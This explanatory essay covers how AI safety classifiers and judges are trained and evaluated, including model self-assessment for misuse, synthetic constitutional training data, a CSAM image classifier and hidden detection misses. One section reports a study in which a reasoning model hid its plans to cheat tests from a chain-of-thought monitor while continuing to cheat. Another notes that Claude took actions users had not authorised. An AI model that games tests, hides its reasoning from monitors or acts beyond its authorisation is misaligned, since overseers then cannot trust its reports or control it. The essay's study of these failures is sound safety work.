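The arrangement causes a problem if the developer later trains a new student on the large judge's verdicts. The 50 unsafe messages that the small classifier missed never reached the judge, so they are absent from the new training data. If most of them were requests presented as fiction, the data would contain few such requests, and the new student might miss them too. The developer can send the judge a random sample of the messages that the small classifier passed, but the sample would need about 57,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 50.

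### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the exchange. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory.

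Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations for harm using examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article summarising Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview read the safety rules and wrote example assessments of conversations. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude on these, computing the loss only on the assessment and not on the preceding conversation, so Claude learned to describe harmful requests without learning to write them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on six criteria, including the right category of harm and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

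Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the classifier is also a model, the 78% measures how often Claude agreed with its flags, not how much real misuse Claude caught. Suppose the classifier's flags are all correct but it misses 10% of harmful conversations. Claude's true recall could then range from 70%, if it also misses all of those, to 80%, if it catches them all. The lower end is more likely if the classifier tends to miss the same conversations as the model used to train Claude.

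The 1% is also measured against the reference. If the reference flagged 10,000 of a million conversations, Claude would flag 7,800 of them and another 9,900 that the reference passed. More than half of Claude's flags would then count as false alarms, although some might be real misuse that the reference missed.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, one review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US organisation that collects such reports. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. It also recorded cases in which Claude had taken actions that the user had not authorised. These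 findings are good evidence that a student can add to a company's existing checks, but they don't show how much misuse remains.

Every night the system groups its flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. It does not block anything while the user is talking to Claude. Requiring several flags makes random errors less harmful. If an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in a thousand. But systematic errors accumulate. If Claude regularly misjudges a hospital pharmacist's questions about lethal doses, the pharmacist's account could go to the safety team every day.

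Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on them. Detection hardly fell, and recall on fraud stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This is like the second row of the direct test of inheritance in the previous section, where the student sees no labels for fictional requests. Claude evidently knew enough about fraud from its other training to recognise it, so leaving out a type of harm may do little damage if the student is capable. The experiment did not include wrong labels, so it does not show whether a teacher that labelled fraud as safe would have suppressed this ability.

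A small student model may have less knowledge to draw on. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. Guard models are usually small, so Claude's results are a poor predictor of how well they would handle a missing category.

### Training examples written from a constitution

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic introduced a method for training classifiers on synthetic prompts and answers. A language model writes them using a constitution, a set of written rules on which content is allowed and which is forbidden. This reverses the usual order of labelling, because the model writes text to fit a given label, whereas an ordinary judge labels existing text.

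Using a model to write unsafe examples solves the shortage of them, since it can produce thousands in a category that rarely appears in real traffic. It also changes where mistakes come from. Some texts may not fit their intended label, and a second judge could look for those. Missing kinds of request are harder to notice. For a rule against giving dangerous doses, the model might write many blunt requests for a lethal number of tablets but no indirect ones, such as a question that mentions the tablets on a grandmother's bedside table. The student might then fail on indirect requests even if every label in its training set is right.

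Anthropic used a similar method to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on this list to train and test a classifier. In Anthropic's test on synthetic exchanges, the classifier recognised every harmless one and almost 95% of the concerning ones. The list is valuable because the government experts know far more about nuclear weapons than an ordinary labeller. But if the training and test prompts both came from the list, the test can't reveal a warning sign that the experts left out.

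### Child abuse images, where people check the flags

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects reports of CSAM, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. The labels therefore probably came from people who examined the images, not from a language model.

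People also check the classifier's output. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that organisations get access only if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST is OpenAI's partner in the launch, so it isn't a neutral observer. The reviews are useful for labelling because they give human decisions on difficult real images, but they don't cover images that the classifier passed.

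OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At another, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two figures are hard to compare because a ban is a different decision from confirming an image, and abuse may be more common on one platform than the other. ROOST notes, citing the model card, that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

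The most useful results in the card are the unfavourable ones. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so the classifier missed images in the first group 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no model cards.

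Human labels evidently did not prevent a large gap between groups, though the published results don't show whether the labels, the choice of images or something else caused it. Outsiders can't easily investigate because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

### When the judge marks the student's reasoning

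Some training methods have a judge read the chain of thought of the model being trained, as well as its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a reasoning model on programming tasks. A second language model read the reasoning, and the model being trained lost reward when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat the tests. When this penalty put too much pressure on the reasoning, the model learned to hide its plans and still cheated often. The researchers therefore recommend against applying strong pressure of this kind.

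The same could happen in safety training. Suppose a judge lowers the score of an assistant's answer to the tablet question whenever the assistant considers naming a dangerous dose in its reasoning. The assistant can raise its score by leaving that thought out, even if it still names the dose. The developer would see fewer such thoughts and might conclude that the assistant had become safer. A judge can still label the reasoning to alert people to problems, as long as its labels aren't used in the reward.

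Filtering puts weaker pressure on the student's reasoning than reinforcement learning does. In Deliberative Alignment, the judge also has access to the reasoning when it selects fine-tuning examples, and the student then learns to imitate the reasoning in those examples. But the selection happens once, on fixed examples, so the student can't keep adjusting its reasoning to score higher. Baker and colleagues applied their penalty throughout reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm filtering does.

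OpenAI put no direct pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, because it wanted people to see how the model reached its verdicts. As a result, the reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy the model received. A student model that learns to write such rationales could learn the invented rules along with the real ones. Where a rationale quotes the policy, software can check that the quoted words appear in it, and the developer can drop the examples that fail. This filtering doesn't push the judge to hide anything, because the judge is not being trained.

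### Checking the grader

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about a model's safety is only as reliable as the evaluation that supports it. Anthropic uses its own models to grade Claude's answers, with human review as an additional check on accuracy. The grader performs the same task as a judge that labels training data, so grading errors can also make a badly trained student model look safe.

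In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic asks them to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harm. A developer can test a grader in the same way. The test needs more than dangerous answers, because a grader that failed everything would get a perfect score on those. For the tablet question, people would first agree on which answers pass, then give the grader some that name a dangerous dose, some that refuse to discuss safe storage, and some that help without naming a dose.

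Anthropic has also tested how much Claude models raise their rating of a transcript when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the increase as less than 0.2 points out of 10 for that model and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. These results are reassuring about the effect of naming the author, but they don't rule out the preference for familiar wording that Awuni and colleagues found, which can occur when no author is named.

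Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what a safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Batalis compares evaluations to laboratory experiments, which can be well designed and still not justify a broader conclusion. The self-assessment evaluation measured Claude's agreement with a stronger classifier on conversations with Claude. This supports the claim that Claude can do much of that classifier's work at a lower cost. Claiming that Claude catches 78% of misuse would require human labels for a sample that included conversations neither model had flagged.

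### The misses nobody sees

One recent review shows how hard it is to rule out that a model judge has missed harmful content. Anthropic discovered that its filters for biological weapons had been off for its contractors' conversations with Claude. There were 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test Claude's safeguards, and 62 came from neither.

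Staff read the 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the roughly 378 from the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the tests, because finding 30 harmless transcripts is still compatible with about 35 harmful ones among the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job testing the safeguards, so the test transcripts deserved a closer look.

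The review depends most on the conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag. If the model had missed 1,000 dangerous conversations among the 133 million, people would have had to read roughly 400,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. A practical check would target likely weak points, for example by inserting known harmful conversations of different kinds and counting how many the model flagged.

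Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over eight months, which it says are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. The cases show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is. They also include only detected misuse, so they leave out any type that every system misses, however common it is.

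According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But it has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with this access could have people label a random sample of unflagged conversations and a larger sample from areas where they suspect a blind spot. They could then publish the miss rates without revealing the conversations.
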